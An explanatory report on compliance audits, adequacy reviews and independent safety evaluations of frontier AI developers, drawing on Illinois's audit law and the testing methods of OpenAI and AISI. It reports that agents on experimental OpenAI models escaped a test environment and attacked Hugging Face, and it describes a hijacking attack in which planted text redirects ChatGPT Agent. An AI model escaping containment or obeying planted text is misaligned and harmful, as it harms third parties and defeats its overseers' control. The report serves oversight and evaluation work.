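# Third-party audits and independent safety evaluations of frontier AI developers

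## What outside checks are meant to establish

In third-party assessment of frontier AI, outside bodies check the companies that build the most capable AI models, or check the models themselves. These assessors may be non-profit research groups, commercial firms or government institutes. Some read a company's records and interview its staff to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Others try to get a model to do something dangerous and record how far they get. People call both kinds of work "audits", although the first produces evidence about a company's conduct and the second about a model's behavior.

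### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A model that is frontier at launch can therefore lose that status as newer models improve. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch or substantially extends what an existing one can do, for instance through further training or by connecting it to tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. A company that only builds products on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer.

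A safety framework is a document in which a developer commits in advance to how it will handle severe risks. The developer lists the risks it tracks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For each risk, it sets capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which its ordinary precautions are no longer enough, and names the safeguards required at each one. It also specifies who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and who may approve the model's release.

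OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, which tracks cybersecurity among other risks and has a threshold for it named High and a more severe one named Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that a model at the Critical level, given the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra is the first of its models to fit this description and therefore needs stronger safeguards. One possible safeguard is restricting access. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI also gave the Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it on 5 November 2026 only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier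 AI risk* (November 2026) describes a decision procedure with a safety review before each stage of a model's life, an internal Safety Advisory Group and board-level oversight.

OpenAI set those thresholds, judged whether its models had crossed them and decided what to do next. Developers normally do all three themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading developers, describes frameworks in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its mitigations.

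### Why a developer's own report is weak evidence

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to distrust self-assessment, even when everyone involved is honest. First, people who have built a system together share assumptions about it, tend to keep their doubts to themselves, and may lack the expertise to foresee how outsiders will misuse it. Second, the company has a conflict of interest because it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release while also competing to release it. This puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early.

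There is decent evidence that developers have blind spots. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test models before release, found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. These cases are weaker evidence about the conflict of interest, since the developers let the testers in and acted on what they found.

A company's published report may also leave out the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether a result carries over to real use or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some gaps are legitimate, because a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon would be useful to that person.

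The developer also controls the standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework that August. The revision may well make the rules stricter (OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead). But a company that can rewrite its framework can change what compliance requires and then truthfully report that it complied.

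In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (November 2026) alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while failing to comply with its own internal policies. No court has tested these allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

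According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If that is right, someone at OpenAI could have honestly reported during the attack that the containment rules were working. This matters even if the state loses, because an honest report of compliance is unreliable when the company's own monitoring has failed.

### Three questions

An outsider who wants to know whether a developer is handling its risks needs to find out three things, each suited to a different check.

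1. Does the developer do what it committed to in its framework? A compliance audit addresses this. The assessor compares the company's conduct with the framework, or with a law.
2. Would the framework keep risk at an acceptable level if the developer followed it to the letter? This calls for an adequacy review, in which the assessor judges the framework itself.
3. What can this particular model do, and do its safeguards hold? An independent safety evaluation addresses this, with outsiders testing the model or attacking the safeguards.

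In Astra's case, a compliance auditor would want records showing that the safety reviews took place before each stage and that the stronger safeguards were running by the time they were required. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether OpenAI has set the Critical threshold so high that a model just below it could still do great damage under weaker protections. An evaluator would test what Astra can break into, then try to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

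A developer can follow a weak safety framework perfectly. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system." An auditor could confirm that claim, but nobody would learn much from it. They therefore want auditors to check companies against the law and industry best practice as well as the companies' own promises. In principle, a developer could also write a demanding framework and skip half of the procedures, and its latest model could still do well in outside tests because it happens not to be very dangerous.

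The three checks also depend on each other. A company has to add safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, so an auditor who confirms that the company applied the right safeguards for a High model is relying on somebody's measurement that the model was not Critical. If that measurement was wrong, the auditor has approved safeguards for the wrong level. Conversely, a test result such as the number of vulnerabilities a model can exploit gives nobody a reason to act until somebody has decided how many are too many.

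Lawmakers can require companies to disclose evidence that others can check. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management, so they write the first version of the standard themselves. But they must disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labour as a way to gather evidence before anyone sets stricter rules.

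### Assessment, evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues define the general terms most carefully. Verification means checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Assessment covers any work that involves verification, evaluation or both, even something as informal as a blogger spending an evening testing a chatbot.

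An audit, more narrowly, is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. Brundage and colleagues advocate "frontier AI auditing", which uses deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims and evaluate its systems and practices. Such audits come in four grades of confidence, which they call AI Assurance Levels.

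In this vocabulary, a compliance audit is mostly verification. An independent safety evaluation is evaluation of a model, and an adequacy review is evaluation of a document and the company's plans for carrying it out. "Frontier AI auditing" covers all three.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks that this lumps together two jobs with little in common. He distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. To generate a fact is to produce an observation that nobody had before, typically by running a test. To analyse evidence is to work out what a body of facts implies about risk, and the company may have reported most of those facts itself. Shlegeris sorts existing and proposed projects in a table:

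- He puts the dangerous-capability tests of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and of the UK AI Security Institute under fact generation.
- METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models goes under evidence analysis, so one organisation can do both jobs.
- A proposal from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, for third-party compliance reviews also goes under evidence analysis.

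Shlegeris finds it "pretty weird" that widely cited papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine the two. He thinks they require different skills, and he doubts that people who break into a company's network to test its security benefit much from working for the same organization as people who write the overall risk judgement. He also suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts during the period of greatest risk, with the company reporting the rest.

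The point about skills seems right, and it conflicts with Brundage and colleagues less than it first appears to, because they accept that individual audits may specialise as long as the whole field covers everything. The division of facts is harder to reconcile with the weakness of self-reporting, because an analyst who works from facts the company supplied can spot a bad inference more easily than a false premise. Somebody outside the company has to check at least the premises on which the conclusion depends. Brundage and colleagues provide for this in their scheme, where auditors take fewer of the company's statements on trust at higher assurance levels.

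### "Third-party" and "independent"

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "third-party" to describe people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system. "Independent" means free from influence, and assessors can be more or less independent. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, Bogen (2025) looks at who controls which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are made public.

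A third party can score poorly on all of Bogen's criteria for independence. In November 2026 OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company, from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents their work as independent and sets out rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that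 assessors can ask to speak to other staff. On Bogen's criteria these limits make the assessors less independent, although they are still third parties.

An internal reviewer has some independence if management can neither overrule nor dismiss them. Some outsiders do not check claims. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers also bring in third parties for extra expertise or capacity during busy periods of testing.

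Even careful writers use "third-party" to imply "independent". A workshop report from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, calls for better terminology but describes third-party evaluations as independent of company interests.

### One word for several checks

Bogen observed in January 2025 that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to expose its failures, has two aims that need different testers. Finding harms that nobody foresaw takes a broad mix of people who are free to test as they choose, while checking whether a known safeguard holds may need only a few specialists.

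Usage in late 2026 is no more consistent. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, auditors are people who evaluate AI systems. In Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, they resemble accounting firms and verify safety protocols and legal compliance. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* is about outside testing of models. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI assurance, treats the "independent assessments" in the White House's accord with AI companies as audits. Political coverage also mixes the terms. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, then raises the question of whether the next House will pair "audits"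 with mandatory fixes. With the broad sense in Brundage and colleagues, which includes judging a company's practices against best practice, the word covers all three questions.

This looseness can mislead readers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the auditor's more limited task. A reader who hears that a developer has passed an independent audit may conclude that its model is safe, when the auditor may only have confirmed that certain meetings took place.

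The rest of this report uses the following terms consistently, even where assessors or lawmakers prefer others. "Third-party assessment" covers every outside check, much as it does in CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). "Compliance audit", "adequacy review" and "independent safety evaluation" each refer only to checks that address one of the three questions. In the last term, "independent" means only that the testers come from outside the developer; how free they are of its influence is a separate matter in each case.

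## The case for compliance audits

By May 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework. The people who carry out a framework know whether the company follows it, but customers, governments, rival developers and many of the company's own directors and employees mostly have to guess. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) argues that an outsider should check the company's conduct against its framework, and works through how one could do it. (This is the GovAI proposal that Shlegeris classifies as evidence analysis.) The paper calls this a "review" because "audit" tends to suggest a legal duty, a more formal process and a higher level of confidence, but the procedure is the same as a compliance audit's.

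### What an auditor can establish

A framework clause constrains nobody if no conduct could breach it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic complies with that clause whether or not it consults experts, so an auditor has nothing to grade. Homewood and colleagues suggest that auditors list such clauses in their reports. The company can then replace the clause with an if-then commitment that names the conditions under which it must consult, so that an outsider can identify a skipped consultation as a breach.

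Much of what a framework requires also happens outside the model. The developer has to guard the weights of unreleased models (the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy), read the monitoring alerts, and delay a launch if the safeguards aren't ready. Testing the model cannot show whether the developer did these things. California's suit against OpenAI partly concerns lapses of this kind. An auditor with access to the monitoring logs might have found out before the Hugging Face attack whether the promised oversight was running.

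Compliance auditors can start work before researchers agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities. Suppose a framework promises a test for biological-weapons assistance before every release, with the result going to a named executive. The auditor has to find out whether staff ran the test before the release and whether the executive saw the result. She does not need to judge how well the test predicts real harm. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) defends Illinois's audit requirement as relatively modest because the auditor verifies compliance and does not judge the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards, where benchmarks remain contested. However, a company can pass the audit with a bad test if it runs the test on time, so whether compliance implies safety is a separate dispute.

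Auditors could build on existing practice. Outsiders already check compliance in finance, nuclear power, oil and gas, and aviation, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires certain large online platforms to undergo independent compliance audits. AI developers already accept narrower audits. Anthropic holds an outside certification for ISO 27001, an information-security standard, and OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls. By 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had also committed to commissioning compliance reviews of their frameworks.

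Homewood and colleagues expect audits to improve developers' behaviour as well as document it. They cite research in other fields which found that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that staff sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior management. Both effects seem plausible at AI companies, but the evidence comes from elsewhere, and expecting an audit can also lead people to improve their behaviour only until the audit is over.

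The other benefits Homewood and colleagues list come from assurance. A board that receives the full findings can fix gaps it did not know about. Governments and customers can check the company's claims against a second source. Competitors may benefit most, because some developers, including OpenAI and Meta, define acceptable risk partly by what rivals have already deployed. A developer that can see its rivals keeping their commitments has less reason to cut its own precautions. Homewood and colleagues think published results could ease the pressure to release untested models.

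### How an audit proceeds

An auditor cannot directly test a commitment such as keeping a safety case accurate after deployment. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) Somebody first has to decide what the company would be doing if it were keeping the commitment. Homewood and colleagues take this one as a mock objective and support it with five controls, meaning policies, processes or technical measures that modify a risk:

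- The company has designated two team members to monitor the safety case.
- It maintains a protocol by which the on-call engineer escalates incidents.
- It maintains a system by which product managers sort user feedback.
- Staff review the threat model, their account of who might cause harm and how, every quarter.
- The team holds a meeting about the safety case after each release.

Before the audit, the company or a firm it hires identifies or designs the controls and puts them in place. The auditor can then give a yes-or-no answer on each control.

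The auditor next collects records. For the quarterly review she wants four sets of minutes, and for the meetings after each release she wants a list of releases to compare with the meeting notes. Approval emails, request tickets and escalation threads are especially useful because staff wrote them while doing their work, before anyone asked whether the company had complied.

Interviews cover what the documents leave out. The auditor might ask one of the two monitors when she last changed the safety case and what prompted the change. Staff can drift from a written procedure without anyone updating it, and a manager who sees only the document may sincerely describe a process that staff abandoned months ago.

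The auditor then tests a random set of controls for each objective. She can do a walkthrough, following one case from beginning to end. For example, she might pick a user complaint, find out who received it and how they ranked it, and check whether it reached the monitors. She can also run an incident drill to see whether the on-call engineer follows the protocol. A clean result is stronger evidence when she samples more cases.

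Suppose an auditor finds minutes for only three of a company's four quarterly reviews. The company fails that control on a yes/no scale, but on a three-level scale it would probably be rated partially compliant. The circumstances matter too, since missing a review in a quiet quarter is less serious than missing one just before a major launch. If the records are too incomplete to judge, the auditor can report that she could not determine compliance.

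The auditor's report describes the deviations and the remaining uncertainty. The board and senior management usually get the detailed version, and other readers may get a summary. The company then has to decide what to fix and whether to hold anything back until the fixes are made. The next auditor can check whether the fixes lasted.

Five yes answers would not prove that the safety case is accurate, because both monitors could miss an error. The result is informative only to the extent that the controls match the objective, and in this scheme the company normally chooses the controls.

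An auditor can also judge compliance in two other ways. The first is to grade the framework's clauses as written, which costs less and gives outsiders results they can match to the published document, but leaves a lot to the auditor's interpretation. The second is to use a maturity scale, which describes several levels of quality for each process. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds, a company at the lowest of five levels does little or no forecasting. At the third level, which is often the target, it consistently follows a fully described process and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At the fifth, its forecasters consistently match the accuracy of superforecasters, people with exceptional prediction records. Homewood and colleagues think a maturity scale probably goes beyond a compliance review, which needs only the one level that counts as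 compliant.

### Who audits, what they see and who hears about it

Homewood and colleagues treat these as choices for a company that volunteers for an audit, and group the options into three packages. The Big Four are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Big Four firm | Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
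| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| Yardstick | Framework as written | Light set of controls | Detailed set of controls |
| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement that the audit took place | Overall result in public, summary report to key stakeholders | Summary report in public, detailed results to key stakeholders |
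| Response to breaches | No delays | Hold back chosen steps, such as a release, until a few key areas are in order | The same, for a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

No single type of firm has all the skills needed for compliance audits. The Big Four have long experience of compliance work and of handling confidential information, and in 2017 they audited every company in the S&P 500, but they know little about frontier AI. Consulting firms offer little that the Big Four lack. As of 2025, evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research had deep technical knowledge but limited staff and no experience of compliance reviews. Specialist AI audit firms can turn vague policies into working procedures, but most of their experience is with companies that deploy AI products, and their own security tends to be weaker. Security firms are good at protecting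 sensitive material but have less experience judging how a company governs itself. Law firms know how to interview people, and attorney-client privilege can protect what they learn, though that protection may appeal more to the company than to the public.

This is why the table includes combinations. A joint team costs more to set up, and when several firms share a finding, it can be unclear which of them is accountable for it.

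The four kinds of information range from general to sensitive, and each gives the auditor better grounds for her findings than the one before but exposes more of the company's secrets. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails. Operational sources, such as staff interviews, message threads and walkthroughs, show the auditor the work itself. Technical sources include system logs, evaluation results and access to the model.

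Disclosure involves a similar trade-off. Employees and managers may talk more freely if the findings stay private. The nuclear industry generally keeps its peer reviews confidential, although a plant can announce that one took place. But knowing only that an audit happened tells an outsider very little. A company can publish a summary and give governments or large customers a fuller report under a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the auditor write the summary, so that the company cannot select only the flattering findings.

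A company can also decide before the audit which breaches would delay which actions. For example, it might agree not to deploy a new model while its process for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is noncompliant. This gives managers a strong reason to fix the process, but they might rush and do it badly.

An annual audit is predictable, which reassures outsiders and gives staff a date to prepare for. If a planned release triggers the audit instead, staff prepare when it is most useful, but the company risks a delayed launch and will probably resist. Ad hoc timing lets the company choose a moment when it expects to pass.

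Some combinations make no sense, such as using an evaluation firm when the auditor may see only organisation charts and board minutes, because nobody can test detailed controls from those documents. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two packages for a first audit. The minimalist package seems barely worth having as a check on self-reporting. By their own account, structural sources give limited assurance of actual compliance, and the public might not learn the result.

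### What audits cost the company

The most obvious drawback of compliance audits is the money and time they take. The company has to pay fees, take part in interviews, and have lawyers supervise disclosure and senior managers negotiate the terms. Some of these expenses do not shrink with the scope of the audit, so Homewood and colleagues worry that smaller AI companies could not afford one. An internal review beforehand and a single liaison can reduce the expense.

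The security risk of an audit is harder to estimate. An auditor may see how a developer protects its model weights, and a careless or dishonest auditor could expose the weights to theft. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The figure is not specific to auditors, so it mainly shows that outside access carries some risk. Companies can reduce that risk by logging which files the auditor opens, dividing access among the auditor's staff, or having them read documents in a supervised room. Banks and cloud providers routinely admit private auditors on such terms. An auditor may also find security weaknesses that the company had missed.

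A compliance audit can wrongly find a company non-compliant, which damages its reputation, or wrongly pass it, which falsely reassures everybody. An auditor who wants to keep a large client has a reason to err toward passing it.

Employees may also keep concerns to themselves because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry that a confidentiality agreement forbids it. If a launch would raise the company's value and everyone on a team would share in the gain, the whole team has a reason to keep quiet. The company also faces a legal risk, because an audit that shows it knew of a danger and did nothing could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and whistleblower protection can ease employees' fears but do little about their shared financial interest.

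### The Illinois audit requirement

Homewood and colleagues wrote about voluntary audits, but Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that no other state has such a requirement.

The Act defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training used more than 10^26 computational operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, and recurs every year.

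From the same date these companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. The company must describe its approach to each subject but largely decides how strict that approach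 is.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that contains the framework duty. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check the developer's conduct against both the framework and the statute. The section also requires a transparency report with each new model and regular summaries to the state of the risks from internal use, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents and the whistleblower protections are elsewhere in the Act, which apparently puts them outside the required audit. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor would still examine part of that subject.

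The Illinois statute does not require the auditor to test any model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", which could easily be read as more than the statute requires. A developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, but it could seemingly comply by stating that it used none.

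The report must also explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has designated senior people with real authority to implement them. The auditor lists her team and any conflicts of interest, explains her method, describes the information she reviewed and signs the report.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes. But the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. If it uses those powers heavily, she may struggle to keep a record that another professional could check.

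To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the auditor and the developer from having any financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The broader question of conflicts of interest includes whether these rules are enough when the developer also picks the auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. These rules require more public disclosure than any of Homewood and colleagues' three packages, in which detailed results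 go only to selected readers.

Illinois's response to breaches is closer to the minimalist package. A bad audit does not oblige the company to delay a release, but the company risks a lawsuit from the Attorney General, who alone can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company commits a violation if it fails to commission an audit or breaks its own framework. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the published finding may worry it more than the fine.

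The Act forbids retaliation against employees responsible for addressing catastrophic safety risks who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not name the auditor among the protected recipients. Other whistleblower law may protect employees who talk to the auditor, but they might reasonably want to know whether it does before deciding what to say in an interview.

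### California and New York stopped at disclosure

Illinois took most of its law from two earlier ones, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) compares those two in detail, and set beside the Illinois statute they look like this:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final version | Illinois SB 315 |
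|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual from 2028 |
| Critical incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
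| In force | January 2026 | 2027 | January 2027 |

In all three states, a large developer publishes its framework and the state can seek fines. California and New York don't require an outside auditor to check whether the company follows its framework. An attorney general can sue over a breach, but first has to learn of it from an incident, a whistleblower or the company itself.

When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced New York's RAISE Act in 2025, he wanted developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. The original bill would have required large developers to retain auditors to verify compliance and report every year to the attorney general. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that legislators removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower protections before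 passing the bill that June, amid concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. The same week, a California policy working group published a final report recommending third-party audits.

The NYU Stern Center attributes the loss of the audit requirement to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that the legislature passed before Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the bill at the end of the year, already lacked the requirement. That version still forbade developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

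Hochul removed those provisions. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53 and got legislators to accept it as the base, with a handful of changes to strengthen it. She signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), signed the agreed amendments the following March.

An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have required a yearly third-party report on whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. Representative Daniel Didech introduced it in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315, which is unusual support for a new regulation. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

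### No accepted standard yet

The main objection to the audit requirement was practical. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that frontier model safety has no such standards, no recognised audit method or certificate, and no body that licenses auditors. Developers would therefore face a penalty for not getting an audit, even though the auditors and standards it depends on do not exist. NetChoice asked the state to drop the requirement, or at least to commission a study first and start the audits only once the necessary foundations were in place.

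Part of NetChoice's testimony no longer applies. NetChoice complained that nobody could audit a ban on deployment that creates "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the enacted law contains no such ban. It also objected to the phrase "meaningful human oversight", which the law still uses in its definition of catastrophic risk without defining it.

The NYU Stern Center calls the objection weak. Audits do not begin until 2028, about eighteen months after the governor signed the Act, which gives developers, regulators and auditors time to build what is missing. The Center also expects the law to create demand for audits, and that demand to produce auditors and methods. The second argument is a fairly good answer to NetChoice's proposal to wait, since firms have little reason to develop an audit that nobody has to buy.

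Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, accept NetChoice's description of the gap but do not treat it as a flaw in the law. They point to an insurance investigator who opened a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, before that profession existed. They also cite the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, around which financial auditing developed its independence rules and documented methods. Both co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have an interest in the profession they call for. Their examples suggest that demand for checking can come before mature standards, but do not show that eighteen months is enough.

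"No standard" can mean either that auditors lack methods or that they lack agreed criteria. Auditors already know how to gather evidence, test controls and document findings, and Malackowski and Malackowski observe that large accounting firms can audit an organisation against a stated control framework, which is the form of audit Illinois requires. But nobody has agreed on how to turn a frontier developer's promises into criteria, or on how many deviations are compatible with "substantially complied". One auditor might accept a note that a safety review took place, while another would ask to see what the reviewers read. Until auditors settle such questions, readers will not be able to compare one developer's clean report with another's.

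Time alone will not settle this, because the Act assigns nobody to write the criteria. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the Illinois emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and that developers replace the vague clauses in their frameworks. If neither happens, the first auditors will have to improvise criteria, although they could still establish plain facts, such as whether a company ran a promised test before a release. The agency must issue its first annual report, including any recommended changes to the Act, by 1 January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

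## The case for independent safety evaluations

The main argument for independent safety evaluations is that outsiders who want to know how large the danger is should test the model itself. Severe harm would come from what models can do and what they tend to do. Developers do not program a model's abilities line by line, so even the people who trained it have to test it to find out what it can do. A compliance auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test its framework promises and still not know whether the model can hack into a bank, because the answer may not be anywhere in the company's files.

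Developers test their models too, so the case also depends on outsiders finding things that developers miss. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the testers found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which planted text redirects the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. An auditor reading OpenAI's records would have found several layers of security and a programme of internal testing, all of them real. (OpenAI chose to publish this success, so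 the case doesn't tell us how often outside testers find nothing.)

Outsiders can also choose which dangers to look for. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, lists this among the benefits of independence. A government tester also knows secret information about real attackers that a company would struggle to get.

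### The steps of an evaluation

Testers start with a threat model, such as an attacker who already has a foothold in a company's network and wants an AI model to carry out the rest of the attack. If the threat were an inexperienced criminal instead, AISI would want the prompts to reflect a novice's limited knowledge, and testers might copy them from recorded sessions with real novices. Testers also need to cover the whole threat model, because an AI model can be weak in one area of cyber work and strong in another.

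Next, testers build tasks. They can't let a model attack a real company, so they need a stand-in and some evidence that it is a fair one. The simplest stand-in is a set of questions that software can mark. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets tools and has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Experts can also probe the model by hand. In an uplift study, testers compare people who attempt a task with the model's help against people with only ordinary tools such as internet search. For the scenario where an attacker already has a foothold, AISI uses a cyber range, which it describes as a simulated network of computers whose weaknesses form a chain, starting where an attacker first gets in.

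The best of these methods are slow, so in 2024 AISI was piloting a tiered approach. Automated tests took a few days. A worrying result led to one or two weeks of manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks of expert probing. A quick test could miss a problem, and then nobody would order the slower ones. AISI called it an open question how far the quick tests can replace the slower ones.

The testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. They reword the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, remove its safeguards, or build software around it that supplies tools and lets it retry. They also decide how much computation it may use, which can change the result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six tasks that would each take an expert more than eight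 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task, the model solved five of the six every time. When AISI lifted the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

A tester who had stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated the model. Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their elicitation methods on the same tasks they later test it on, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

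Scoring is easy when the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't. For written answers, AISI has another AI model apply a marking guide written by experts, and checks its marks against those of human graders. Interpreting a score also requires a comparison, such as how long an expert takes to do the task. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and relied on estimates for the rest.

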